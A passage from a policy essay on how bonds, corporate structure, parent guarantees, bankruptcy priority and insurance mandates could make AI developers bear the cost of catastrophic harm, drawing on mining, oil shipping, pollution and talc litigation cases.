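With an industry-wide trigger, the bond would pay out once total losses from AI passed a set level, which would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible. But it would also weaken each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk, because all the developers would share the savings. Suppose five equally risky developers share a $500 million bond with a 12% coupon, so each pays $12 million a year. If one halves its own risk, the expected loss on the bond falls from 2% to 1.8% and the coupon from 12% to 10.8%. That developer saves $1.2 million a year, while the other four save a total of $4.8 million without reducing their own risk.

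Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and reply that each developer's coupon could depend on that developer's own index score. If the score captured the improvement, the careful developer would get the full $6 million. This would work in principle, but only the index would distinguish careful developers from careless ones, since an industry-wide payout does not identify which developer was careless.

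Investors may not want the bonds at any reasonable price. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, which makes ordinary catastrophe bonds attractive to funds that own shares. An AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall sharply just as the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would cost them money, so they would presumably want a higher coupon.

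If the bonds still didn't sell, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. That may be right, but investors could also stay away because they can't estimate the risk at all, or because a few small bonds aren't worth the cost of studying them. A regulator that required the bonds would then have to ban deployment or relax the rule. The Bureau of Land Management wants to relax its own rule partly because small operators can't find affordable bonds, and AI developers would have more political influence than small oil companies.

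### AI risk bonds and the choice of trigger

Under a related design, the AI risk bond, the escrowed money would go directly to victims. This would help victims if the developer went bankrupt, because its other creditors couldn't claim a share. Outside auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

The basic pricing is simple. Let p be the yearly chance that investors lose everything, r what they would get back from a safe investment of one dollar, and R what the bond pays if no disaster occurs. Investors who care only about the average need:

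R = r / (1 − p)

If a safe dollar returns $1.04 and p is 2%, the bond must return about $1.061. If the developer halves the risk, the bond needs to return only about $1.051. Cautious investors would want more in both cases. In the formal model behind the proposal, investors are cautious and accept a lower return when a system does less harm on average or, for most systems worth considering, when its effects are easier to predict. The developer would therefore save money by improving its safety work and its disclosure.

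The weak point is that developers would write their own triggers. The argument for allowing this is that any official list of disasters would soon be out of date, and that investors would punish a developer for a trigger that was vague or too narrow. Investors might well punish vagueness, but they should prefer a narrow trigger because they lose money when it is met. A developer could halve p by making its model safer, or by redefining the trigger so that half the disasters no longer count. Either way, the return it pays investors would fall from $1.061 to $1.051. Redefining the trigger costs the developer nothing and leaves victims of the excluded disasters without the money. A regulator could close this gap by setting a minimum definition and adding to it as new dangers appear.

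Catastrophe bonds also typically last three to five years. If investors settle the return at the sale, the price won't reflect the developer's conduct over those years. Reti and Weil's floating coupon is better in this respect because it can change after the sale.

Auditors paid by the developer may be lenient, as credit rating agencies have been. The proposed safeguards include having a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, barring auditors from selling the developer other services, and checking a random sample of their reports. These safeguards would reduce favouritism, but even an honest auditor would still need access to the developer's systems.

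### Why cleanup is easier to bond

A mine's regulator knows that the mine will close, where it is and who holds the permit. It can estimate the cleanup cost from the area of disturbed land and the price of moving earth, and it can correct the estimate as conditions change. In 2017 Wyoming reduced one mine's bond by almost $35 million, largely because fuel had become cheaper and the operator could share equipment with a neighbouring mine. Inspectors can visit the site to see whether the operator has done the cleanup.

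An AI catastrophe may never happen, and if it does, it could cost $1 billion or many trillions. It could start from a copy of the model that the developer no longer controls and spread through other companies' computers in several countries. A regulator can't calculate the size of a bond from known expenses such as diesel, as it can for mine cleanup, and a bond for the full amount might be larger than any developer or investor could fund.

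One gap in coal regulation looks more like the AI problem. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond doesn't cover treatment. When pollution appears anyway, often late in the mine's life, the operator may not have the money for a larger bond. An AI regulator that licensed only models it considered safe could make the same mistake, because it would estimate the expected cost of a catastrophe as close to zero for each model it approved.

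Cleanup bonds would suit some narrower duties of AI developers. If a developer went bankrupt, someone would have to keep its model weights secure or delete them, preserve its safety records, and help customers switch off systems that depended on its models. A regulator could estimate the cost of that work in advance, hold enough of the developer's cash to cover it, and check that the work was done.

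## Subsidiaries, shell companies and bankruptcy

When a regulator holds a developer's cash, victims can count on that money even if the developer fails. Otherwise, victims depend on the liable company's assets, and the people who set up a company decide what assets it will have.

Limited liability protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts just as it protects a small shareholder. A corporate group can therefore put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, give the subsidiary little money, and lose only that money if something goes wrong.

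Suppose the developer in the worked example, which has $50 billion, moves its model into a subsidiary with $2 billion. A $200 billion disaster would now cost the group $2 billion. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion a year to $40 million, and the safety measure that halves the risk saves it $20 million a year instead of $500 million. A counterparty would have charged for a hedge against the same loss, but the subsidiary costs little more than lawyers' fees, because the victims bear the other $198 billion without being paid to take on the risk.

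*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) argues that borrowing and delay make this worse. In bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on particular assets, and accident victims share what is left with the other creditors. So the more of its assets a company pledges to lenders, the less it can lose to victims. Owners can also close the company before the harm appears. State law commonly lets victims pursue the former shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years, but some chemicals cause disease decades later.

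### When courts look past the company

When a court pierces the corporate veil, it disregards the legal separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay. American courts usually want evidence of abuse, such as an owner who mixed the company's money with their own or used the company to commit fraud. Giving a company too little money for its risks strengthens the case against the owner but is seldom enough by itself. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) describes a similar question about whether a firm is liable for hiring an independent contractor too poor to pay for its own negligence. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that the firm could be liable, but abandoned that position in 1993.

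A parent company can also be directly liable if it ran the dangerous operation itself. After the Exxon Valdez spill, a court held Exxon Corporation criminally liable for the conduct of its subsidiary Exxon Shipping, on the ground that Exxon controlled the subsidiary. This rule can discourage a parent that wants to avoid liability from supervising its subsidiary's safety, because supervision can be used as evidence of control. In an earlier case against Standard Oil, much of the evidence that the company controlled a contractor was that it had given the contractor safety manuals.

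Fraudulent transfer law lets creditors recover assets that a company moved to keep out of their reach, or that it gave away or sold too cheaply when it couldn't pay its debts. Creditors usually have to act within a few years. The law works best against a company that strips itself of assets after a danger has appeared, and is much weaker against a subsidiary that never had any assets. A developer that sets up a poorly funded company before it trains a model is therefore safer than one that does so after an accident.

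### Small firms in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. A large firm can stop doing its dangerous work and buy the output from a small company, which may no longer exist when its workers fall ill. They found that between 1967 and 1980, more small firms entered hazardous American industries than general trends would predict. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20%.

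That effect is very large for a motive that matters only in hazardous work. Liability may not be the only cause, since the 1970s also brought new federal rules on pollution and workplace safety, which small firms may have found easier to escape. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the study doesn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. That number matters for the choice of remedy, because a rule that makes parent companies liable for their subsidiaries would not reach independent contractors.

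Hansmann and Kraakman nonetheless regard the evidence as strong. They note that tobacco and hazardous waste companies had publicly acknowledged using subsidiaries to avoid liability. Philip Morris, for instance, created a holding company so that claims against one of its businesses wouldn't reach the others. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that tort liability may be a poor way to control hazardous industries, but Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the same findings could instead be a reason to reconsider limited liability.

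### Pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling

A Supreme Court ruling provides better evidence. The federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. Until 1998, some appeals courts held parent companies liable for a subsidiary's site more readily than others did. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the tougher approaches and held that a parent had to pay only if a court could pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself had run the polluting facility.

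The ruling gave parent companies new protection only in the parts of the country where courts had been tougher on them. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents didn't, before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the first group.

Those subsidiaries don't seem to have produced more. They invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and Akey and Appel found no sign that companies had moved production between plants. Less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase in pollution, which fits the judgment-proof model. If a subsidiary can pay for its own cleanup, the parent bears the cost through the value of its shares in the subsidiary, whether or not a court can hold the parent liable.

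The companies didn't choose the timing of the ruling, so this is much closer to an experiment than a count of new firms is. However, it measures routine pollution, not rare disasters. The effect is also modest, perhaps because emission limits and concern for reputation still restrained the companies, or because parent companies already had some protection before 1998.

A study in the *Strategic Management Journal* found a larger difference. Each extra layer of companies between the parent and a site was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. But this could be because parents put their dirtiest plants at the bottom of the corporate structure, which would protect the parents without making any plant dirtier.

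### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

Oil companies had both a reason and a way to shift their risks to other companies. After the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress raised the limits on shipowners' liability in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and let states set their own. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 set no limit on corporate liability. Tanker owners warned Congress that large, responsible carriers would be replaced by companies that owned a single ship and little else. At least one entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil and own it during the voyage, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel.

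Brooks uses a simple model to show why an oil company might refuse such offers. A shipment is worth 100 if it arrives safely and nothing if the oil spills. Careful shipping costs 10 and has a 1% chance of a spill, while careless shipping costs 2 and has a 2% chance. A spill causes 1,000 in damage. If the oil company ships the oil itself, it is careful and expects to make 79. An independent shipper with assets of 500 is careless, because it can't pay the full damages. Together, the two firms then expect to make 86, so both can gain if the oil company hires the shipper.

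That changes if a court might make the oil company pay what the shipper can't. The table shows how much the two firms gain from the contract at different probabilities of that happening.

| Chance that the oil company must pay the rest | Gain if a spill costs 1,000 | Gain if a spill costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | −0.5 | −5.5 |

Brooks concludes that greater liability reduces contracting out if there is any chance that the hiring company will be held liable for the contractor's harm. His own numbers support that only when the chance is above 50%. Below that, greater liability makes hiring a contractor with few assets more attractive. A legislature that raises damages without making it easier to hold the hiring company liable could therefore make evasion more common.

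Oil companies apparently thought they would have to pay. The large companies carried 28.8% of American domestic crude shipments in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990, and their share stayed above 60% until at least 1996. In Britain, which hadn't changed its liability law, the large companies' tanker shipments rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. Chevron and ARCO explained that they wanted to control the quality of their own shipping. Companies that kept using independent ships began inspecting them much more thoroughly.

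The size of the jump should be treated with some caution. Congress passed the act in August 1990, too late to affect most of that year's voyages, and the large companies' share of the American tanker fleet didn't grow noticeably until 1993. The shipping figures record who operated each vessel, so the companies may have started operating ships they didn't own. The fleet figures also suggest that business didn't shift to small carriers, since the large companies' share of capacity rose from 30% in 1990 to 42% in 1996. Worldwide, independent owners' share was growing.

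The figures can't show whether large oil companies shielded themselves by moving ships into subsidiaries with few assets, because Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. A company that did this would appear to have kept the risk. Many oil companies did move their American shipping into separate subsidiaries. Exxon renamed its subsidiary SeaRiver, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Exxon cited the new law as one reason for the name change but denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

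Spills from tankers and barges fell from an average of about 2.9 million gallons a year from 1985 to 1989, excluding the Exxon Valdez, to 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996. Liability is only one possible reason, because the act also required new tankers to have double hulls.

### Johnson & Johnson's Texas two-step

Johnson & Johnson used a "Texas two-step" to try to contain liabilities it already had. Tens of thousands of people claim that its talc products, including baby powder, gave them cancer, which the company denies. In a Texas two-step, a company uses Texas law to divide itself into several companies and chooses which of them gets each asset and debt. The new company with the debts then files for bankruptcy.

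In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson split its consumer business into two new companies. One got the products, and the other, LTL Management, got the talc liabilities and some funding but no operating business (Mayer Brown, *Opinion Alert*, 2023). LTL filed for bankruptcy the same month and asked the court to stop talc lawsuits against Johnson & Johnson as well, although Johnson & Johnson wasn't bankrupt.

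If LTL had received only debts, the claimants could have challenged the split as a fraudulent transfer. To prevent this, Johnson & Johnson promised LTL up to $61.5 billion, the full value of the consumer business, to pay talc claims, according to Temple Law School's *The Third Circuit's New One-Step*. LTL's lawyer told the bankruptcy court that $2 billion was more than the company could reasonably owe.

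In January 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ordered the case dismissed. Only a company in financial distress can use this kind of bankruptcy, and the parent had promised the subsidiary so much money that it didn't qualify. The court called the funding agreement "an ATM disguised as a contract". Reed Smith's *Impending financial distress is critical fact in good faith finding* notes that the more money a parent promises its subsidiary, the harder it is for the subsidiary to justify filing for bankruptcy.

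LTL filed for bankruptcy again that April, after it and Johnson & Johnson replaced the funding agreement with a weaker one. The courts dismissed that case too. Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, then proposed a $9 billion settlement through a bankruptcy court in Texas. A judge rejected the proposal in 2025 and Johnson & Johnson didn't appeal, according to ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026).

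The company has since done better in the ordinary courts. In July 2026 a federal judge ordered about 69,000 claimants to explain why the court shouldn't dismiss their cases, after their witnesses had been unable to show a direct link between its talc products and cancer (*Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer*, Claims Journal, 2026). Within a week, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims if at least 95% of the claimants take part. It would pay no more than $3 billion in 2027 and nothing further until 2028.

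The company had already settled most of the lawsuits over mesothelioma, another cancer. In one mesothelioma case that went to trial, a jury awarded $1.9 million, according to Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*.

The two-step paused lawsuits against Johnson & Johnson and moved the dispute over how much it would pay from juries to a bankruptcy court, but it never freed the company from paying. The Third Circuit's rule doesn't bind courts elsewhere in the country, and judges in North Carolina, where LTL first filed, have let a subsidiary of the paper company Georgia-Pacific stay in bankruptcy for years over asbestos claims.

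An AI developer that tried a two-step after a catastrophe would face the same dilemma. If it promised the new company enough money, the court might dismiss the bankruptcy, and if it didn't, the victims could challenge the split. A developer that had put its model in a poorly funded company from the start would face neither problem, because the company would be in financial distress and the developer wouldn't have moved anything out of the victims' reach after the accident.

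### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion?

In mid-2025, Trout thought a $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI start-ups. Investors at the time valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, but OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Trout thought OpenAI's investors might either rescue it or try to get their money out.

Anthropic would now pass the test. Its stock market listing raised several times $20 billion, and at the offering price the shares under its lock-up agreements would be worth nearly $1.3 trillion. OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a quarter, so its ability to pay a claim depends on how much of its investors' money is left at the time. Anthropic could end up in the same position, since developers raise cash to spend it on computing.

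A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe could destroy those earnings, so a high market value doesn't ensure that the company can pay victims. Suppose a developer has a market value of $1 trillion, $60 billion in cash and $40 billion of secured debt. It could pay a $20 billion claim from its cash. But if a disaster causes $200 billion of harm, customers may leave and regulators may suspend the model. If a buyer would then pay only $30 billion for the business, the developer would have $90 billion, including its cash. The lenders would take $40 billion, leaving victims with $50 billion, a quarter of their losses.

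The developer couldn't raise the rest of the money by selling shares. If an investor put in $100 billion, all of it would go to the victims, and the investor would be left with shares in a bankrupt company.

Trout's test also counts money that a court might be unable to reach. He judged xAI more likely to be able to pay than the other start-ups partly because its backer, Elon Musk, had a fortune of about $374 billion. But limited liability protects Musk like any other shareholder, so he could choose not to contribute. Similarly, if the liable company is a subsidiary of a technology group with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, victims can count on the group's money only if the parent is also liable or has promised to pay.

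### What a separate model company would own

Frontier developers already divide ownership and control among several legal entities. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its board and held about 26% of its shares at the time, while Microsoft held about 27%. Anthropic's founders hold their special voting share through a separate company.

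Data centres often belong to separate companies too. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture building its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta kept 20% and agreed to rent the site.

These structures affect what victims could collect. If Meta's AI caused a disaster, its victims could claim Meta's share of the venture but not Blue Owl's. At Anthropic, a rule that made the controlling shareholder pay would apply to an entity that has many votes but perhaps very little money. The structures do not show an intent to evade liability, however. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganised partly to raise capital, and companies in many industries rent expensive buildings instead of owning them.

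A developer that wanted to separate its riskiest model could move the model's weights, training code, customer contracts and some staff into a new company. The new company could rent computing from others, license the parent's brand, and pay out its profits as it earned them. The rent, license fees and profit payouts would be hard to challenge as fraudulent transfers if the rent and fees were fair and the company could pay its debts at the time.

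Most of the remaining assets would lose their value in a disaster. A regulator might forbid anyone to run the model, and customers could cancel. Trout noted that California voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could leave too. Chips are easier to sell. He estimated that the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus supercomputer were worth about $4 billion, but he couldn't tell whether xAI owned or rented them.

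A developer also has reasons not to do this. Talc was a small part of Johnson & Johnson's business, but for OpenAI or Anthropic the main model is the business, and a large customer might refuse to depend on a company with no money. If the parent's staff trained the model, the parent could be directly liable anyway. A poorly funded company seems more likely for a risky side project, or when a developer licenses a model to an independent start-up.

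### Making the parent pay

The simplest remedy is a parent guarantee, a promise by the parent to pay whatever its subsidiary can't. The table shows how much the $50 billion group in the worked example would save each year by halving the risk of disaster. The group's total assets stay the same, but the amount victims can reach changes.

| Structure | Most the group can lose | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
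|---|---|---|
| One company | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Subsidiary with $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Subsidiary with $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Subsidiary with $2 billion and a full parent guarantee | $50 billion | $500 million |

The guarantee restores the original incentive without making the group set money aside. The group still wouldn't buy a safety measure that costs $1 billion a year, but it would buy one that costs $300 million, which neither subsidiary would buy without the guarantee. The guarantee's terms matter. In the talc cases, Johnson & Johnson and LTL were able to replace their first agreement with a weaker one. A law could give victims or a regulator the right to enforce the guarantee, and forbid the companies from weakening it without the regulator's consent.

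**Liability tied to control** would make any company that directs a model's training pay for the harm the model causes. The ARCH Act's clause on parents and subsidiaries that share day-to-day control of AI development works this way. It would hold liable a group that ran its subsidiary's training and then denied responsibility. But it could also repeat the problem with Standard Oil's safety manuals. A parent that reviewed its subsidiary's safety tests would create evidence of control, so it could reduce its legal risk by never asking about them.

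Liability could instead depend on ownership rather than supervision. Hansmann and Kraakman propose that all shareholders pay for a company's unpaid accident damages in proportion to their shares, and cite others who would remove limited liability only within corporate groups. Under the narrower version, a parent would pay for its AI subsidiary's unpaid damages whether or not it supervised the training, so it would have good reason to supervise the training well. The rule would need to cover more than wholly owned subsidiaries. If it applied only above 50% ownership, a group could avoid it by keeping 49% and finding friendly investors for the rest.

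A **minimum capital** requirement would make the liable company hold enough money itself. The Oil Pollution Act imposed a similar requirement on tanker operators, who could meet it with their own wealth or insurance. Brooks reports that the required amount rose from $150 to $1,200 per ton of a ship's registered size. For a 100,000-ton ship, that is an increase from $15 million to $120 million, still far below the roughly $2 billion Exxon agreed to spend on restoring the environment after its spill.

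Some shipowners also delayed complying with the new requirement. An operator could keep using an old certificate for up to three years, and a ship that changed operators could get a new certificate under the old rules. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615. An AI law that gave existing companies time to comply could produce a similar rush to set up new companies. The law would also have to exclude model weights and other assets that a disaster could make worthless from what counts toward the requirement. Otherwise, a subsidiary could meet the requirement and still have nothing to pay with.

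**Priority for victims in bankruptcy** would mean that they are paid before secured lenders. Suppose the developer's $50 billion of assets includes $30 billion borrowed from secured lenders. Without priority for victims, the lenders take their $30 billion after a disaster and the victims get $20 billion. The owners therefore have only $20 billion to lose, and halving the risk saves them $200 million a year.

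If the victims were paid first, they would get the whole $50 billion and the lenders would get nothing. The lenders would then charge at least $600 million a year for a 2% risk of losing $30 billion, and half that if the developer halved the risk. The total saving would return to $500 million a year. This depends on lenders being able to judge the developer's safety and adjust the interest rate as its safety changes. With a fixed rate, the developer would have to refinance the loan to get the lower rate.

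Priority for victims would also encourage lenders to buy data centres and rent them to developers instead of lending. The lender would still own the data centre if the developer went bankrupt, so the victims' claim on the developer's assets wouldn't cover it. Unless the law treated some long leases as loans, a developer could keep using $30 billion of chips and buildings that its victims couldn't claim.

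## Liability insurance, captive insurers and cover for punitive damages

A parent guarantee lets victims reach more of a corporate group's own money. Liability insurance adds money from outside the group, but whether the company still has a reason to be careful depends on the policy's terms.

### How an insurer can restore the incentive

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion, which it could afford to pay. A safety measure that costs $12 million a year would halve that chance. The table shows how much the measure would save the developer under different terms, before subtracting the cost of the measure.

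| Terms | Yearly saving | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Flat premium, developer pays the first $500 million | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, premium follows observed care | $20 million | Yes |
| Flat premium, no payout if the measure is missing | $40 million | Yes |

The safety condition in the last row gives the developer a stronger incentive than having no insurance. A developer that ignores the condition pays the premium and still bears the whole expected loss of $40 million. But a condition covers only the precautions the insurer thought to write down, and the insurer's refusal to pay can hurt victims if the developer has no money. A law could require the insurer to pay victims first and then let it recover the money from the developer, as a surety does.

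To use premiums and conditions, an insurer has to find out what the policyholder is doing. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) describes how fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. The insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they wanted honest tests. Weil proposes that insurers play the same role for AI. They would sell yearly policies and reassess a developer whenever it began a major training run or decided to release a model's weights.

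An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy. If the law requires insurance, a developer that can't get it has to stop the activity that requires cover, and a company that earns billions from a model would pay for almost any precaution to avoid that. The threat of refusal is much weaker if the developer can buy the same cover from a less demanding insurer.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan and pollution in China

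Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. In the 1990s Michigan ended a state fund that had paid for cleanups, and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Leaks fell by more than 20%, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and more than $400 million in avoided damage. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners had a reason to close or replace them early.

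The study compares private insurance with a public fund. It shows that risk-based premiums work better than a scheme without them, but it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance.

Chen and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence of Moral Hazard*, found the opposite effect among Chinese firms: those with environmental liability insurance performed worse on pollution. Firms that expected problems may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would produce a similar pattern unless the study fully controlled for this. Trout also cites a 2023 study of Chinese pollution insurance that found a weak improvement at best.

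Trout reconciles these results by distinguishing frequent, minor pollution from rare, serious accidents. He thinks insurers work harder to prevent losses that could seriously hurt them. Insurance staff told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He also cites an experiment in which insurance made people less careless about very unlikely losses than about more likely ones.

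That distinction does not fit fuel tanks well. The Michigan figures imply an average saving of about $130,000 per leak, which no insurer would call a catastrophe. Pricing seems to explain the improvement better. The Texas drillers whose environmental records improved also bought cover from insurers that looked at their finances and past spills. Fuel tanks and oil wells are numerous and fairly similar, so an insurer can learn which ones leak. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers and, for catastrophes, no past claims.

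### Why competing insurers may do little

Even an insurer that knows how to reduce accidents may not profit from doing it. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, point out that rivals can benefit from its research. Suppose an insurer spends $30 million finding out how to stop AI agents escaping from test environments, and its customers adopt the method. A rival can then offer those customers a lower premium, because they have become safer and the rival has no research spending to recover. An insurer that expects this will spend less on research.

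Abraham and Schwarcz also collected cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. But they accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

A single insurer would not have rivals to copy its research, and Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But he identifies a drawback under negligence law, where courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of the industry. If a monopoly insurer developed a better safety method, it could raise the standard for all its policyholders and make them liable for accidents they would not have had to pay for before. The insurer would therefore have a reason to bring the worst developers up to the usual standard, but less reason to raise that standard. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays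 for the harm whatever other developers do.

### What AI developers can buy

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. One proposed exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A policyholder could therefore lose cover for a claim because the victim alleged that AI was used, even if the allegation was false.

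Insurers may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG obtained one and said it had no current plans to apply it. But the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. In July it was drafting another for AI agents.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, examined whether eight common types of business insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 13 were covered, 9 had limited cover and 90 had none. The figure of 90 overstates the gap, because a policy for employment disputes, for example, is not meant to cover a patent claim. Still, some AI risks had no cover under any of the eight policy types.

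Specialist insurers have started to sell policies written for AI. An article from EconoFact compares this with the early market for cyber insurance, when insurers also lacked data on past losses. According to CSIS, Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a particular AI system's performance falls below an agreed level. An insurer can test performance in advance, but such a policy is more suitable for a bank that uses AI to screen mortgages than for a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon.

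Most cover for AI accidents today probably comes from older policies that don't mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expect these policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts, but that the policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for a single error. A developer may therefore be so well insured against some small accidents that it has little reason to prevent them, while having almost no cover for a catastrophe.

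Prices reflect the same uncertainty. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit each year, and cover for technology companies' professional mistakes costs 0.3% to 3%. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6% to 10%. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If the chance of a full payout were 2% a year, the premium would be three to five times the expected loss. Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover.

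Developers' known cover is small. OpenAI had up to $300 million for new AI risks in late 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, but Insurance Journal reports that another person put the figure significantly lower. Even $300 million would be only 0.5% of the $60 billion that Semafor reports OpenAI had raised from investors, and would pay for only 0.15% of the $200 billion disaster in the worked example. Insurance on this scale can't do much to make a developer careless about catastrophe.

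In an October 2026 filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company might not have "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, but this warning agrees with what insurers and brokers report.

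Anthropic's insurance didn't pay for all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company was also paying more to insure its directors and officers against lawsuits.

The insurers' withdrawal gives solvent developers more reason to prevent accidents, because those without cover have to pay for their own. But it also leaves no outsider with money at stake to inspect the developer, and victims have to rely on the developer's assets.

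### Trout's two mandates

Weil and Trout both want governments to make developers buy insurance. In December 2025, Trout described two ways to write such a law and argued that most of the benefit depends on the details.

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy cover | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small | Named catastrophes |
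| Amount of cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for dangers such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | An insurer with a rating of A or better, but not a pure captive |

Insurers would probably be willing to meet the demand the weak mandate creates. Trout expects several to compete for customers and to learn about the risk by waiting for claims. Waiting works reasonably well for chatbot errors, which happen often, but poorly for catastrophes. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest developers would use their captives.

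Under the strong mandate, an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it, rather than wait for the first claim. With only a few customers, it could also spend far more inspecting each one. Trout proposes that the law require insurers to search regularly for new threats. He notes that after September 11, 2001, insurers began to model terrorist attacks that they had not previously considered.

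But no ordinary insurer is likely to sell a $2 billion policy of this kind, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to set up an industry mutual. If developers didn't, the government would force insurance companies to cover the risk together through a pool. Without a mutual or a pool, the mandate would stop frontier development, which Trout considers a bad outcome.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from a mandate, but he reports that it didn't fund his research. Its $50 million policies also seem a better fit for the weak mandate he rejects than for the strong one he recommends.

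The strong mandate would add less to the financial incentive than its size suggests. At a 2% chance of disaster, fairly priced cover of $2 billion costs $40 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer in the worked example $20 million in premiums, on top of the $500 million it saves by protecting its own assets. If the insurer charged 10% of the limit and halved the price for a safer developer, the premium saving would be $100 million. In both cases, the developer wouldn't pay $1 billion for the safety measure. Most of the mandate's benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, conditions and research.

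An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit pays the same amount whether the harm comes to $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has no more reason than the developer to pay for a shutdown system. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme losses than a paid auditor does. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some government oversight of the largest dangers.

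Weil adds that many precautions reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses. Strong containment, for example, would have helped in the Hugging Face breach and could help against a much worse escape. The limit on cover therefore matters less for large failures that begin the same way as smaller ones. This overlap helps less when a model's flaw causes no smaller losses before an uninsurable one.

### How a captive satisfies the rule

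A captive lets a developer comply with an insurance mandate without finding anyone else to take the risk. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself and has discussed creating a captive. CSIS reports that Anthropic has also explored one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

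Suppose the developer in the worked example has to carry $2 billion of cover. It sets up a captive insurer, funds it with $2 billion of its own money, and pays it a premium of $40 million a year. The developer now has a policy and an insurance certificate to show the regulator, but the premium has only moved from one part of the group to another.

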